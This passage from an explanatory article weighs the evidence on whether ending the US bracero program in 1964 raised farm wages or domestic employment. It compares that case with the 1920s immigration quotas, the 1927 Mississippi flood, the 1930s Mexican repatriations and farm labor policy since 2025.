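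The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance. The 4,324 state-quarters in the first row are not independent observations, because a state's wages in one quarter are similar to its wages in the next. Clemens and colleagues therefore calculated standard errors that treat each of the 46 states as a single cluster of related observations.

The last column is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from 0.1 as the one shown if the true semielasticity were 0.1. It is below 1 percent for the hourly wage in both periods and below 3 percent for the daily wage. The corresponding probability for a true semielasticity of 0.4 is below 1 percent in every row. Clemens and colleagues therefore rejected both predictions of a wage gain.

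### What "fails to reject zero" means

In the abstract of the published article, Clemens and colleagues write that they "fail to reject zero labor market impact". This is a weaker claim than saying that the impact was zero. A test rejects a value when the data would be very unlikely if that value were true. Failing to reject zero means that the data are consistent with no effect, but also with other values close to the estimate.

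Plausible values are commonly taken to lie within two standard errors of the estimate. For the hourly wage from 1948 to 1971, that range runs from −0.21 to 0.05. In a state where braceros were 30 percent of seasonal workers, this means anything from a 6 percent loss to a gain of a little over 1 percent, or about a penny on a wage of $1 an hour.

Critics of the bracero program had expected a raise that workers would notice, and the range excludes a raise of that size. A small gain or a small loss is still possible. The range accounts only for chance, so it would not cover an error in the design, such as wages in the unexposed states growing faster for unrelated reasons.

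### What happened to jobs

Wirtz had also said that excluding braceros created jobs for American workers, so Clemens and colleagues ran the same comparison for the number of domestic seasonal workers in each state and month from January 1954 to July 1973.

In the graph, the average high-exposure state lost tens of thousands of braceros, measured in the busiest month of the year. The number of domestic workers did not rise to replace them, and the gap in that number between high- and low-exposure states was about the same before and after exclusion. It did rise slightly above its trend in the high-exposure states between 1964 and 1966, which is probably the increase Wirtz noticed, but a similar rise occurred in states that had never had braceros.

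The regressions measured employment both as a number of workers and as a logarithm, which gives proportional changes. Each figure below is the estimated change for a state whose entire seasonal workforce had been Mexican, so a state with an exposure of 30 percent would see 0.3 times as much:

| Domestic seasonal workers | Change in number | Standard error | Change in logarithm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
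| All | −6,949 | 9,094 | −0.311 | 0.509 |
| Local | −2,971 | 4,678 | −0.472 | 0.738 |
| Intrastate | −9,083 | 9,778 | −0.997 | 0.639 |
| Interstate | 579 | 1,128 | −0.574 | 0.458 |

The estimates for the three types of worker do not add up to the total because the regressions for intrastate and interstate workers use about 40 percent fewer observations. None of the estimates is distinguishable from zero. The estimated effect on the total number of workers changes from slightly negative to slightly positive when the regression covers only 1960 to 1970 (1,843, with a standard error of 6,859) or only states that had braceros (312, with a standard error of 7,463).

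The estimated change in interstate workers is very small, so there is no sign that many people moved between states. If exclusion had drawn workers from Ohio to California, it would have made workers scarcer in Ohio too. Wages might then have risen in both states, and a comparison of the two would miss the gain.

These employment results are less precise than the wage results, and how much they rule out depends on the measure. When employment is measured as a number of workers, the estimate for a state with an exposure of 30 percent is a loss of about 2,100 domestic workers in an average month, with a plausible range from a loss of about 7,500 to a gain of about 3,400. Even the largest gain in that range would be small next to the tens of thousands of braceros who left the average high-exposure state, though the bracero figure is for the busiest month and the estimate is an average over the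 year.

The logarithmic estimate rules out much less. It implies that domestic employment fell about 9 percent in the same state, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a quarter, which would have been a real success for the policy. This regression also drops every month for which the records show no domestic workers, leaving 6,386 of 10,329 observations. When the government published a report but gave no figure for a state, Clemens and colleagues assumed the number was zero, but some of those blanks may be missing data.

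The study therefore provides strong evidence against a large increase in pay and weaker evidence against an increase in jobs. *A Reproducibility Assessment of "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy"* (Collins, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) found no compelling reason to doubt the original result, but cautioned that such wide ranges make it hard to conclude that the effect was exactly zero.

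## Challenges to the finding, 2020–2026

In March 2020, the economist Robert Kaestner challenged the study by Clemens and colleagues in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*. He reviewed how they had built and used their data, and argued that the problems he found were too serious for the study to detect an effect reliably, because enough errors in wage records can hide a real raise. He called the study's conclusion "tentative at best".

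Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2020) replied in the same journal with *Comment on Kaestner, "Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms"*. They pointed out that Kaestner had not used their published data and code to rerun anything, and that their original article already contained the checks he asked for. They added, correctly, that he had no evidence that pay or jobs had risen either. But this does not answer his objection, because if the data are too poor to detect an effect, nobody will find evidence of one even if it happened.

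Kaestner also doubted that growers had adjusted in the way the study proposed. The tomato record makes that doubt hard to defend for that crop, and San's later patent results also support the study's explanation. The study's wage result, that pay rose no faster in the states that lost the most braceros, does not depend on whether growers bought machines, dropped crops or did something else.

### How bad the data would have to be

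Errors in the wage figures make an estimate less precise. Random errors in exposure, the bracero share of each state's seasonal workers, also pull the estimate toward zero, because some states that look exposed were not, and some that look unexposed were. That would favor the finding of no effect.

If random errors made up half of the variation in recorded exposure, the true effect would be about twice the estimate. The highest plausible wage semielasticity would rise from 0.048 to about 0.095, almost the 0.1 that the model predicts when growers can change only their equipment. But errors that large seem unlikely. Clemens and colleagues list exposure at 61 percent in New Mexico, 32 in Nebraska, 27 in Arizona, 24 in Texas, 23 in California and 21 in South Dakota. No other state is above 9 percent, and 23 states are at zero. Errors would have to average about 8 percentage points per state to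 account for half of that variation, and the survey mostly recorded no braceros where there were none.

The survey's national totals also look reasonable. In the mid to late 1950s, the October count of Mexican workers was about 60 percent of the number of braceros who left Mexico over the whole year, but some braceros came only for spring work and others went home before October.

The employment data are weaker because they contain blanks, which Clemens and colleagues counted as zeros. The blanks usually fell next to months with very low counts. In an earlier version of the study, they also ran the analysis without the blanks. For a state whose whole seasonal workforce had been Mexican, the estimated loss of domestic workers rose from 12,802 to 27,669, and the standard error nearly doubled to 25,400. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, but the estimated loss depends heavily on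 how the blanks are treated.

### The 2026 reproduction

Clemens was also the lead author of a 2016 proposal for a new US–Mexico labor agreement, which he defended in letters that the *New York Times* columnist Eduardo Porter published that October. Because he had a position in the policy debate, a check by other researchers is more valuable. Collins and colleagues carried one out for the Institute for Replication, which reruns published research. They reproduced the main results with the original data and code, then changed three parts of the method.

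Clemens and colleagues had used 1955 as the base year for measuring exposure. A state's bracero share might have been unusual that year, so Collins and colleagues first tried measuring exposure at other times.

They also used a newer estimator. The original regression assumes that every additional point of exposure has the same effect on wages, so an increase from 0 to 30 percent has the same effect as one from 30 to 60. Only New Mexico was near 60 percent, so one state with a small farm workforce could strongly influence the estimated slope. Newer methods for policies that affect places to different degrees rely less on that assumption.

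Finally, Collins and colleagues handled the blanks in the employment data differently. They found no compelling reason in any of these checks to reject the original finding.

Clemens and colleagues had already tested the starting date. If exclusion began with the wage rule of March 1962, their "before" period included almost three years of exclusion, which could have hidden part of a gain. When they moved the start to 1962, the hourly wage semielasticity was −0.019, with a standard error of 0.041. This estimate is closer to zero than the main one and still rules out 0.1.

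### How large a gain the study could have missed

The caution of Collins and colleagues about wide margins of error applies much more to jobs than to pay. The table shows the plausible changes in a state where braceros had been 30 percent of seasonal workers, calculated from the estimates of Clemens and colleagues. Each end of a range is e^(0.3 × (estimate ± 2 standard errors)) − 1:

| Outcome | Years | Largest plausible loss | Largest plausible gain |
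|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 1948–1971 | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Daily pay | 1942–1975 | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| Hourly pay | 1960–1970 | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Daily pay | 1960–1970 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Domestic jobs | 1954–1973 | 33% | 24% |
| Domestic jobs | 1960–1970 | 23% | 21% |
| Domestic jobs, bracero states only | 1954–1973 | 32% | 35% |

To replace every bracero in such a state, the domestic workforce would have had to grow from 70 to 100 percent of the old total, an increase of 43 percent. None of the ranges includes an increase that large. But a gain of 21 to 35 percent would mean that domestic workers had filled between half and four fifths of the braceros' jobs, which a Secretary of Labor could fairly have called a success. The regression on the number of workers, rather than its logarithm, is consistent with a gain of only a few thousand jobs, so the case against a large gain in employment relies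 mostly on that one measure.

Even if domestic workers had taken over every bracero job, the logarithmic regression would have had only about a two-in-three chance of producing an estimate distinguishable from zero. Kaestner's complaint is therefore largely justified for the employment results.

Clemens and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a 12 percent raise in hourly pay, but they had about a one in three chance of detecting a 3 percent raise. They could still rule out a 3 percent raise because their estimate was negative, well below the 0.1 that a raise of that size implies. If something other than exclusion pulled the estimate down, the evidence against a small raise is weaker than it looks.

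### Pay in the comparison states

Something other than the end of the bracero program may have affected farm pay. After 1964, pay rose faster in the states that had never had braceros, which makes the estimated effect of ending the program on pay negative.

One possible reason is the federal minimum wage, which began to cover the largest 1 percent of farms in 1967. Before then, according to Clemens and colleagues, only five mainland states had their own minimum for farm work: California, Michigan, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. The federal minimum would therefore have mattered most in low-wage Southern states such as Mississippi, Alabama and South Carolina, all of which are in the comparison group.

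Clemens and colleagues argue that the minimum wage cannot explain their result, since it began to apply to farms years after exclusion began and would not explain the lack of new jobs. This addresses the concern that a legal minimum kept pay from changing in the bracero states, but not the concern that it raised pay in the comparison states.

Leaving out the states that never had braceros gives a rough test. Pay rose at about the same rate in states with many braceros and states with few, which implies a semielasticity near zero. If the standard error stayed at 0.065, the plausible range would run from −0.13 to 0.13, though it would probably be wider because half the states would be gone. That range still excludes a 12 percent raise by a large margin, but not a 3 percent raise.

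Evidence from 1965 and 1966 supports the finding that farmworkers got no large raise. The federal minimum wage did not yet apply to them, and Varden Fuller found that California's farm pay rose at nearly the national rate in both years.

Ending the program might also have raised pay in the states without braceros. Clemens and colleagues give the example of a grower in Vermont who kept pay low by threatening to bring in braceros, as growers in Arkansas had. Ending the program would have removed that threat and raised pay in Vermont too. But the threat would have been more believable in states that already had a few braceros than in states that had never had any, so pay should have risen fastest in the states with a few, and it did not.

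A rise in crop prices is harder to rule out. When California's tomato crop shrank in 1965, growers elsewhere could have charged more and paid their pickers more. Comparing states would miss a wage gain that reached all of them. The effect on average farm pay was probably small, since the crops that relied most on braceros were a minor part of farming in most other states.

#### Trends before 1965

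To check whether pay and jobs in the two groups of states were already drifting apart before exclusion, Clemens and colleagues estimated a separate difference for each year. They found no significant drift in wages, but they did find one in domestic employment, which disappeared when they kept only the 23 states that had braceros. Their results changed little with that restriction, or when they gave each state its own straight-line trend. The yearly margins of error are wide enough that the wage check could miss a small drift, just as the main estimate could miss a small raise.

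The mechanization of cotton picking could have caused such a drift. The votes in Congress suggest that machines did not cause the end of the program. But Texas cotton growers were already replacing pickers with machines before 1964, regardless of what Congress did, and falling demand for pickers could have offset a wage increase caused by exclusion. Cotton growers in Mississippi and Alabama had access to the same machines, so mechanization would have reduced demand for pickers in the comparison states too. It is unclear which group of states it affected more.

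### Whether other workers replaced the braceros

Kaestner suggested that a wave of unauthorized migrants in 1965 could explain why pay did not rise. If growers hired the same men without papers, farm labor never became scarce, and the episode would not show how employers respond to scarcity.

The braceros did go home. Mexico's government recruited them and recorded each departure and return. In 1963, 189,528 left Mexico and 188,512 came back, a difference of about half a percent. In 1964, 179,298 left and 179,535 came back. These records cannot show whether some of the same men crossed the border again without contracts the following spring.

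Border arrests suggest that few did so at first. Clemens and colleagues found that Border Patrol arrests of Mexicans barely rose in the first several years after exclusion, even though its staff grew modestly. They also cite a count showing that very few newspaper articles described illegal migration from Mexico as a crisis, flood or invasion until the early 1970s. Philip Martin, who disagrees with Clemens about wages, agreed in his 2016 letter to Porter that illegal migration did not surge right away. The large increase came in the 1970s, and the estimated effects on wages are as close to zero when the data stop in 1970 as when they continue.

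Clemens and colleagues ran another test with a broader count of hired farm workers, which included unauthorized workers and year-round employees. This count should have fallen by one for each bracero who left if nobody replaced them, and not at all if other workers replaced them completely. Every version of the test was consistent with a one-for-one fall. They call this evidence only suggestive, because the broader count was missing for 11 of the 46 states.

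There is stronger evidence that legal foreign workers replaced some braceros than that illegal ones did. The number of Jamaican, Bahamian and other foreign seasonal workers barely changed, but growers kept some of their best braceros on green cards. Bracero admissions fell by about 160,000 between 1964 and 1965. Senator Murphy reported 35,000 additional green-card workers, who would have replaced about a fifth of the lost braceros, or somewhat more if they worked longer seasons. That would have reduced any wage increase but not eliminated it.

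Clemens and colleagues also looked at the years when the program was running, so that later migration could not affect the result. When a state's braceros increased by 10 percent, its domestic seasonal workers increased by about 2 percent, and hourly pay rose very slightly if at all. This does not show that braceros helped domestic workers, because growers with a large harvest hire more of everyone, and the two numbers would rise together even if braceros were taking domestic workers' jobs.

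### Union contracts

The strongest rival explanation is bargaining power. In the model of Clemens and colleagues, growers compete for workers and no grower can set the wage. But a union can also raise pay by threatening to leave the crop in the field. After 1964, growers could no longer use braceros to break strikes, as they had before.

The letters Porter published include two versions of this argument. The journalist David Bacon wrote that growers had used braceros to break earlier strikes by Filipino farm workers, who struck again under Larry Itliong in 1965, the year after the program ended. Mexican workers led by Cesar Chavez joined them, and the United Farm Workers grew out of that strike. According to Bacon, the union's contracts of the 1970s and early 1980s gave farm workers the highest inflation-adjusted pay they have ever had.

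Martin reported that pay rose 40 percent in the union's 1966 grape contracts, from $1.25 to $1.75 an hour. He also attributed better treatment, including health insurance and pensions, to the shortage of workers. These contracts may be the source of his 1998 statement that ending the program raised farm wages by 30 to 50 percent.

Clemens replied that farm pay had risen by the same amount in states that never had braceros. This is a good answer to the claim that a shortage of workers raised pay across the bracero states, but a weaker one to Bacon, because a union can win large raises for its members without moving a state's average much. The highest quarterly average in any state from 1948 to 1971 was $1.58 an hour in 1965 dollars, so the grape contracts paid more than the average farm job in any state. If a union won a 40 percent raise for 3.5 percent of a state's hired farm workers, the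 state's average pay would rise 1.4 percent, the largest increase consistent with the main hourly estimate.

The wage data also could not have shown the gains that Bacon describes. The hourly series stops in 1971, when the union's best years were just beginning, and the daily series mostly leaves out California, where the union was strongest.

It is less clear that excluding the braceros caused those gains. Grapes, the crop with the 40 percent raise, had hardly depended on braceros, and the growers' shortage of pickers came partly from the mechanization of cotton. Any raise also did little to close the pay gap with other jobs, which stayed wide for decades.

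Differences among the bracero states also count against it. Growers in New Mexico, Nebraska, Arizona and Texas had relied on braceros more heavily than growers in California, so they lost at least as large a share of their potential strikebreakers. Yet the contracts in Bacon's account were in California, and he proposed that other states copy its law giving farm workers a legal process for forming unions. Ending the bracero program may have made the union's first strikes easier to win, but it did not bring farm workers in the other states the same contracts.

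## Other cutoffs of farm labor, from the 1920s to 2026

The bracero estimates depend mostly on six states that lost many workers in the 1960s. If those states or that decade were unusual in some other way, the finding might not apply elsewhere. Three earlier events provide a check: immigration quotas in the 1920s, a flood that drove Black farm workers out of the lower Mississippi valley in 1927, and a campaign in the 1930s to make Mexicans leave the country. In each case, economists compared places that lost many workers with places that lost few. Since 2025 the United States has been cutting off farm labor again, this time while making legal guest workers cheaper to hire.

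### The immigration quotas of the 1920s

About 800,000 immigrants a year entered the United States in the early 1910s. In 1921 Congress limited immigration from Europe to 360,000 a year, and by 1929 the limit was 150,000. A 1924 law set each country's quota according to how many of its natives had lived in the United States in 1890, when relatively few Italians or Russians had arrived. The share of immigrants from southern and eastern Europe fell from 70 percent in the 1910s to 15 percent after 1924. The quotas did not apply to Canadians or Mexicans.

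Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets*, used these differences to compare 460 local labor markets. They measured each area's exposure by adding up, over all countries of origin:

(share of the area's 1900 population born in the country) × (share of the country's expected immigration that the quotas blocked)

The blocked share averaged 0.925 for southern and eastern Europe and 0.07 for northern and western Europe. An area that was 10 percent Italian would therefore have an exposure of about 9 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for an area that was 10 percent German. Abramitzky and colleagues also controlled for the total share of immigrants, so they were in effect comparing places with the same share of immigrants but from different countries.

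The census did not ask about income until 1940, so they predicted each man's income from his age, occupation and state. Predicted income rises when a laborer becomes a foreman, but not when his employer gives him a raise. By this measure, US-born men who stayed in the more exposed areas did no better than men elsewhere. That was true in cities, farming areas and mining areas, though employers adjusted differently in each.

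#### Farms and mines

In farming areas, nobody replaced the missing immigrants. Farmers shifted from hay and corn, which took more labor, to wheat, which relied on equipment. Abramitzky and colleagues estimate that spending on hired labor fell by about 3.5 percent for each percentage point of exposure. This figure combines wages with the amount of work, so it cannot show what happened to hourly pay. Unlike the counties that lost braceros, the exposed areas did not lose farm value.

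Wheat farmers could also use the gasoline tractor, which had only recently become practical for ordinary farms. Abramitzky and colleagues had no tractor counts from before 1925, so they could not test whether the quotas led farmers to buy more tractors. They cite a 2018 study by Lew and Cater, who found that the slowdown in immigration sped up mechanization on American farms.

This shift began before the quotas. According to History Nebraska, Nebraska had 4,746 tractors in 1918 and 8,888 in 1920, before Congress passed the first quota, and 38,524 in 1930. As with cotton in the 1960s, scarcer labor probably sped up a change already under way, but one state's totals cannot show by how much.

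Lafortune, Tessada and Gonzalez examined the reverse case, in which immigration made farm labor more plentiful. Farms moved away from crops that needed a lot of equipment, and this change in crop mix alone may have been enough to limit the effect on wages. If farmers adjust to both gains and losses of labor, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of the 1920s.

Mine owners had no equivalent of the tractor. Miners still did much of the drilling, blasting and loading by hand in 1920, and machines for this work did not arrive until the 1940s. Mining also relied more on immigrants, who made up 41 percent of miners in 1900, compared with 12 percent of farm workers. States more exposed to the quotas seem to have ended up with fewer mines, and the remaining mines had fewer workers and less equipment per worker. US-born men in mining areas did not gain from the labor shortage, because the industry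 shrank.

#### Cities

City employers found other workers. For each percentage point of exposure, urban areas lost 1.5 recent immigrants per 100 residents and gained about 2.6 other newcomers. Roughly a quarter of the newcomers came from Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean, and most of the rest were Americans from other parts of the country. The estimate falls when Abramitzky and colleagues drop their control for the immigrant share, so the exact ratio is uncertain. They think city pay probably rose at first, which attracted people, and then fell back as they arrived.

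They found a sign of a lasting gain only in factory wages. A fall of one percentage point in an area's foreign-born share went with a rise of about 1 percent in average manufacturing pay. This wage semielasticity of about 1 is more than twice what the bracero model predicts when employers can change nothing, but it is only marginally distinguishable from zero. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because the average included immigrants and would have gone up when low-paid new arrivals stopped coming.

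Xie (2025) estimated how many immigrants the quotas had kept out of each county and found no effect on manufacturing wages. White workers and immigrants already in the country moved into lower-ranking occupations. But Black southerners who moved north during the Great Migration benefited, according to a summary of Xie's results in Marginal Revolution's *The 1920s immigration restrictions* (2025). They took jobs that excluded immigrants would have filled, and those who settled in counties where the quotas had kept out more immigrants had larger economic gains.

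These gains went to people who moved in, though the policy's supporters had expected them to go to workers who already lived there. The newcomers' departure may also have raised pay in the places they left, which a comparison between areas would miss. Abramitzky and colleagues got the same result when they left out the areas that had sent the most people to exposed places. That reduces the concern, but they still describe their estimates only as relative gains and losses.

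### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The region's cotton planters depended on the cheap labor of Black workers and sharecroppers, and had long used the law and the threat of violence to keep them from leaving. The Red Cross housed 45 percent of the flooded areas' Black population in camps, which local planters largely controlled. Guards forced people to work and beat some who tried to leave. Many families never went back to the plantations.

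*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu 2014) compared 163 cotton counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee according to how much of their land had flooded. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones, equivalent to a fall from 50 percent to 43 percent. The gap lasted until at least 1970. Among people traced from the 1920 census to the 1930 census, Black residents of flooded counties were 13.9 percentage points more likely to leave their county. White residents were no more likely to leave, and enough white people moved in that the total population changed little.

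Planters then bought more equipment. The value of farm machinery in the flooded counties had recovered from the flood by 1930. By 1940 it was well above the level in similar unflooded counties, and the gap kept growing until 1970.

The flood also destroyed equipment, but Hornbeck and Naidu give two reasons to doubt that planters simply replaced old machines with better ones. Planters first restored their stock of mules and horses, which suggests they were rebuilding the old way of farming. Counties along other large southern rivers, which had similar land but no flood, showed little of the later change.

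Cotton planters adjusted much more slowly than California's tomato growers, who mechanized in a few seasons. Planters in the 1930s could buy tractors, which cut the labor needed for planting and cultivating by about 30 percent, but they still needed people to pick the cotton. Because they kept workers under annual contracts to secure them for the harvest, they saved less by using tractors in the spring. A machine that does only part of the year's work may therefore spread slowly even when workers are scarce.

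As with the end of the bracero program, switching to machines did not leave landowners better off than they had been with cheap workers. Land values in the flooded counties did not rise relative to other counties, and the planter LeRoy Percy called the loss of labor the most serious problem facing his flooded neighbors.

The flood is strong evidence that farms turn to machinery when they lose workers, but it provides little evidence about pay. The county records that Hornbeck and Naidu used cover people, equipment and land, but not whether the sharecroppers who stayed got better terms or whether those who left earned more in Chicago. White newcomers also replaced much of the lost workforce, so labor may not have stayed scarce for long.

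### The Mexican repatriations of the 1930s

The closest precedent for bracero exclusion, in both its victims and its justification, came during the Great Depression. Between 1929 and 1934, at least 400,000 people of Mexican origin left the United States, about a third of those living there. Some left voluntarily, but local officials pressured or forced many others to go. Between a quarter and a third of those who left were American citizens by birth. Secretary of Labor William Doak argued that their departure was essential to reduce unemployment among citizens.

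Lee, Peri and Yasenov (2021), in *The Labor Market Effects of Mexican Repatriations*, tested that claim in 684 counties across eleven western and southern states. They measured the fall in each county's working-age Mexican population between 1930 and 1940 as a percentage of its total working-age population in 1930. The average fall was 2 percent, but in some counties it was 20 or 30 percent. They followed more than a million US-born men of non-Mexican parentage from the 1930 census to the 1940 census to see what happened to their jobs.

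Mexicans may have been more likely to leave counties where the Depression was worst, which would make their departure look harmful even if it was not. Lee and colleagues therefore used the size of each county's Mexican community in 1910 to predict how many would leave. In some versions, they combined this with whether the county had a railway line to Mexico, which made leaving cheaper. This approach works if the 1910 communities had no other connection to job growth in the 1930s.

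For every 1 percent of its population that a county lost, US-born men there were 0.14 to 0.43 percentage points less likely to have a job in 1940. In a county with the average loss of 2 percent, they were 0.3 to 0.9 points less likely to have one. Men who were out of work in 1930 were less likely to have found a job by 1940, while men who already had jobs were no more likely to lose them. US-born men in these counties also tended to end up in lower-paying occupations.

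US-born men in low-skilled occupations, whom the policy's supporters claimed to be helping, did worst. Their chance of having a job fell by about 1 percentage point for each 1 percent of the population that left, compared with about 0.3 points for men in more skilled occupations.

Lee and colleagues suggest that Mexicans and US-born workers did different jobs that depended on each other. In 1930, 72 percent of Mexican workers were laborers, farm laborers or service workers, compared with 36 percent of US-born workers. When Mexican laborers left, some employers may have closed or moved, and their clerks and foremen would have lost jobs too. The number of factories fell in cities that lost more Mexicans. Some of the Mexican families who left had also been customers of local shops, unlike braceros, who came without their families for a few months. The shops' lost sales would have reduced jobs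 further.

This is stronger evidence against a gain than for a loss of any exact size. The Depression made the 1930s an unusual decade, and the census changed its definition of employment between 1930 and 1940. The estimates also grow when Lee and colleagues control for distance from Mexico, so their size depends partly on how well that control works. Lee and colleagues could match only about 30 percent of the men between the two censuses, and those men were slightly better educated than average.

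In a 2019 version of the study, Lee and colleagues also compared county averages without following individuals, and found smaller employment losses that they could not distinguish from zero. They attribute the difference to US-born people moving in and out of the counties. Following individuals suits the question better, because officials had promised jobs to the people who already lived there.

The results for rural areas are the most relevant to farm work. The overall change in rural employment was not distinguishable from zero, although men who had been out of work were less likely to find a job. This resembles the bracero finding of no detectable gain. The losses in cities were larger and clearer, so the urban evidence is worse for the policy.

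### Farm labor since 2025

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has nearly stopped unauthorized crossings from Mexico and increased arrests inside the country, including in raids on California farms. About half of the workers on American crop farms had been unauthorized since the mid-1990s, so the policy affects a larger share of farm labor than the end of the bracero program did.

In October 2025 the Labor Department warned in a Federal Register rule that the end of unauthorized immigration, combined with a lack of legal workers, threatened the country's food production and prices. The department did not expect enough unemployed Americans to take farm jobs. In 1966 it had credited the end of the bracero program with creating tens of thousands of jobs for Americans.

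The department's solution was to make legal guest workers cheaper. Farmers can hire foreign workers for seasonal jobs on H-2A visas, which are not capped. There were 353,000 of these workers in 2024, according to *Congressional budget amendment and new DOL wage rule* (December 2025), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to unions. That is about four fifths of bracero admissions in the peak year of 1956.

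To protect domestic workers, the government sets a minimum wage for H-2A jobs in each state. According to Hill and Sayre's *As Mexican Farmworkers Flock North, Will U.S. Farms Head South?* (2024), California's minimum rose from $7.27 an hour in 2000 to $17.51 in 2022. The lowest minimum in 2022 was $11.99, in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina. The government calculated each year's minimum from a survey of farm wages that included H-2A workers, so a higher minimum one year raised the average, which raised the next year's minimum. The prevailing wage rule for braceros had the opposite effect because it let low offers set the going rate.

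The October 2025 rule replaced that survey with another, set a lower minimum for less experienced workers, and let employers count free housing toward pay. The United Farm Workers challenged it in federal court. The case matters to domestic workers because the minimum also covers those who do the same jobs on farms that hire H-2A workers.

Congress has also considered opening H-2A visas to year-round work, which would let dairy farms use them. There were 410,000 year-round farm jobs in 2024, so the change could more than double the program. *The Dairy Industry Is Quietly Building a More Exploitable Workforce* (Moran and Quick, 2026) reports that H-2A workers already make up a sixth of the country's farm workers, and that advocates expect an expansion to lower pay across the livestock industry. H-2A workers typically live in housing their employer provides and have limited transportation,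 so organizers have a hard time reaching them.

So the government is removing unauthorized farm workers while lowering the minimum pay for H-2A workers, which makes H-2A workers a cheaper substitute for domestic ones. Growers who lose unauthorized workers can hire H-2A workers before they consider raising pay enough to attract local people. Growers in 1965 had no comparable legal source of Mexican labor, so domestic workers have less reason to expect a raise now than they did then.

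#### What has happened so far

Growers report severe shortages. In July 2026, Zippy Duvall, the president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farm lobby, described a "labor crisis" in *Agricultural labor reform can't wait*. A month later, RFD-TV's *Farm Labor Shortages Grow as Rising H-2A Costs Pressure Producers* (2026) reported that the cost of guest workers was still straining farmers' finances. Growers made similar complaints in 1963, when they also wanted cheaper labor. The complaints may be accurate, but they do not show whether domestic workers' pay has risen.

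Secure Communities, an earlier enforcement program, offers better evidence on US-born workers. It let local police detain unauthorized immigrants, and it increased deportations. The government introduced it county by county between 2008 and 2012. Lee and colleagues cite a 2018 study by East, Luck, Mansour and Velasquez, who used the differences in timing to compare counties. After the program began, counties had fewer immigrant workers, and employment among US-born workers fell, especially among the less skilled. The study covers the whole economy rather than farm work alone, but its findings agree with the evidence from the 1930s.

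The effects of a decline in farm labor appear to vary by crop, as they did after 1964. An article in the September 2026 issue of the *American Journal of Agricultural Economics* examined how the decline affects American crop production. The French agriculture ministry's research blog summarized the article in Bigot (2026), *Pénurie de main-d'œuvre agricole aux États-Unis*, whose title describes the effects as varying by crop.

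Judging by Hill and Sayre's figures, fruit, nuts, vegetables and melons might be more likely to leave the United States now than grain and oilseeds. In 2022 payroll was 36 percent of sales on American fruit and nut farms and about 15 percent on Mexican ones. For vegetables and melons, the shares were 22 and 15 percent. American grain and oilseed farms spent only 4 percent of their sales on payroll, so they would save little by moving.

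Between 2003 and 2022, the value of Mexico's strawberry crop grew 13-fold and its raspberry crop 140-fold, while its corn crop grew 5-fold. Some of this growth started from a very small base, and Mexico's suitable land and its own export industry may also have contributed. Hill and Sayre therefore treat the figures only as tentative evidence that labor costs push production abroad.

### Machines on today's farms

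Researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported in October 2026 that farm automation changes how people work but does not displace them, because the machines still need human knowledge (Quinton 2026, *The Assumption About Farm Automation That May Be Wrong*). The finding seems to contradict the history of the tomato harvester, which engineers at the same campus developed and which eliminated most of the jobs in California's tomato harvest.

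Both can be true. The harvester took over most of the picking, while much of today's equipment does a smaller part of the work, such as steering a tractor or watering a field, and someone still has to supervise it. But a machine can reduce employment without displacing anyone.

In CBS News' *Automation in agriculture offers solutions for farmers* (2024), a farmer in Homestead, Florida, described installing an automated, solar-powered irrigation system partly because it cost less than hiring more people. He farms five acres with a workforce of two. Nobody lost a job, but he might otherwise have created one. A study of how work changes on farms that automate could easily miss this effect, while a comparison of total employment across places would not.

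Many small farmers still doubt that machines are worth buying. They told CBS News that the equipment was expensive and questioned whether it could do the work as well as people. Driverless tractors already work in corn, soybean and lettuce fields, but as in the 1960s, jobs that require handling fresh fruit without damaging it are harder to automate. Growers who cannot automate those jobs can still avoid paying more by hiring guest workers, switching crops or producing in Mexico.

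### When local workers gain

The table shows how employers responded in each of the measured cases and what happened to the workers who were already there:

| Cutoff | Employers' response | Workers already there |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s quotas: farms | Planted more wheat, spent less on labor | No gain in predicted income |
| 1920s quotas: mines | Shrank | No gain in predicted income |
| 1920s quotas: cities | Hired newcomers | No gain in predicted income; possible rise in factory pay |
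| 1927 flood | Bought equipment, used more white workers | No pay data |
| 1930s repatriations | Some urban factories closed or moved | Fewer US-born men in work, mostly in cities |
| End of the bracero program | Bought machines, grew less of some crops | No detectable gain |

There is no clear evidence in any of these cases that the workers already there gained as a group, though employers responded in different ways. Leah Boustan, an economist who studied the 1920s quotas, told BloombergQuint in *Immigration Quotas of 1920s Failed to Aid U.S.-Born Workers' Pay* that immigration is one of several sources of labor, so if the government removes it, "there will be an alternative".

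A labor shortage raises pay for long only if employers have no good replacement for the missing workers and have a reason to keep producing at the higher wage. The lack of a machine is not enough. Mine owners in the 1920s had none, and they cut production. Pay is most likely to stay higher where customers will pay more for the product and cannot buy it elsewhere. California's strawberry growers met these conditions for a while after 1964, though they also hired fewer people.

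Workers can also gain before employers adjust. This happened to tomato pickers in 1965, and Abramitzky and colleagues think pay in northern cities rose briefly before newcomers moved in. Planters in the Mississippi Delta took a decade or more to mechanize, so workers there would have had longer to gain if other people had not moved in to replace those who left.

Black southerners who moved north benefited most clearly from the quotas. Factory owners who had preferred European immigrants now had jobs to fill, and those jobs were better than the ones open to Black workers in the South. A cutoff can therefore help people who can move into better jobs. Farm jobs have rarely been better than the ones local people already had, because they pay much less than most other work.

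The repatriations show how a cutoff can leave local workers worse off. This is most likely when the people who leave do work that other jobs depend on, or spend their wages locally. Braceros did less of both than settled families, which may be why excluding them had no detectable effect on domestic workers, while the repatriations seem to have reduced employment among US-born men. Many farm workers now at risk of deportation resemble the families repatriated in the 1930s more than the braceros. Hill and Sayre report that in 2022 the average crop worker, not counting those on H-2A visas, had lived in the United States for 21 years, and 44 percent had children born there.

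## Rules and proposals that limit AI in place of workers, 2023–2026

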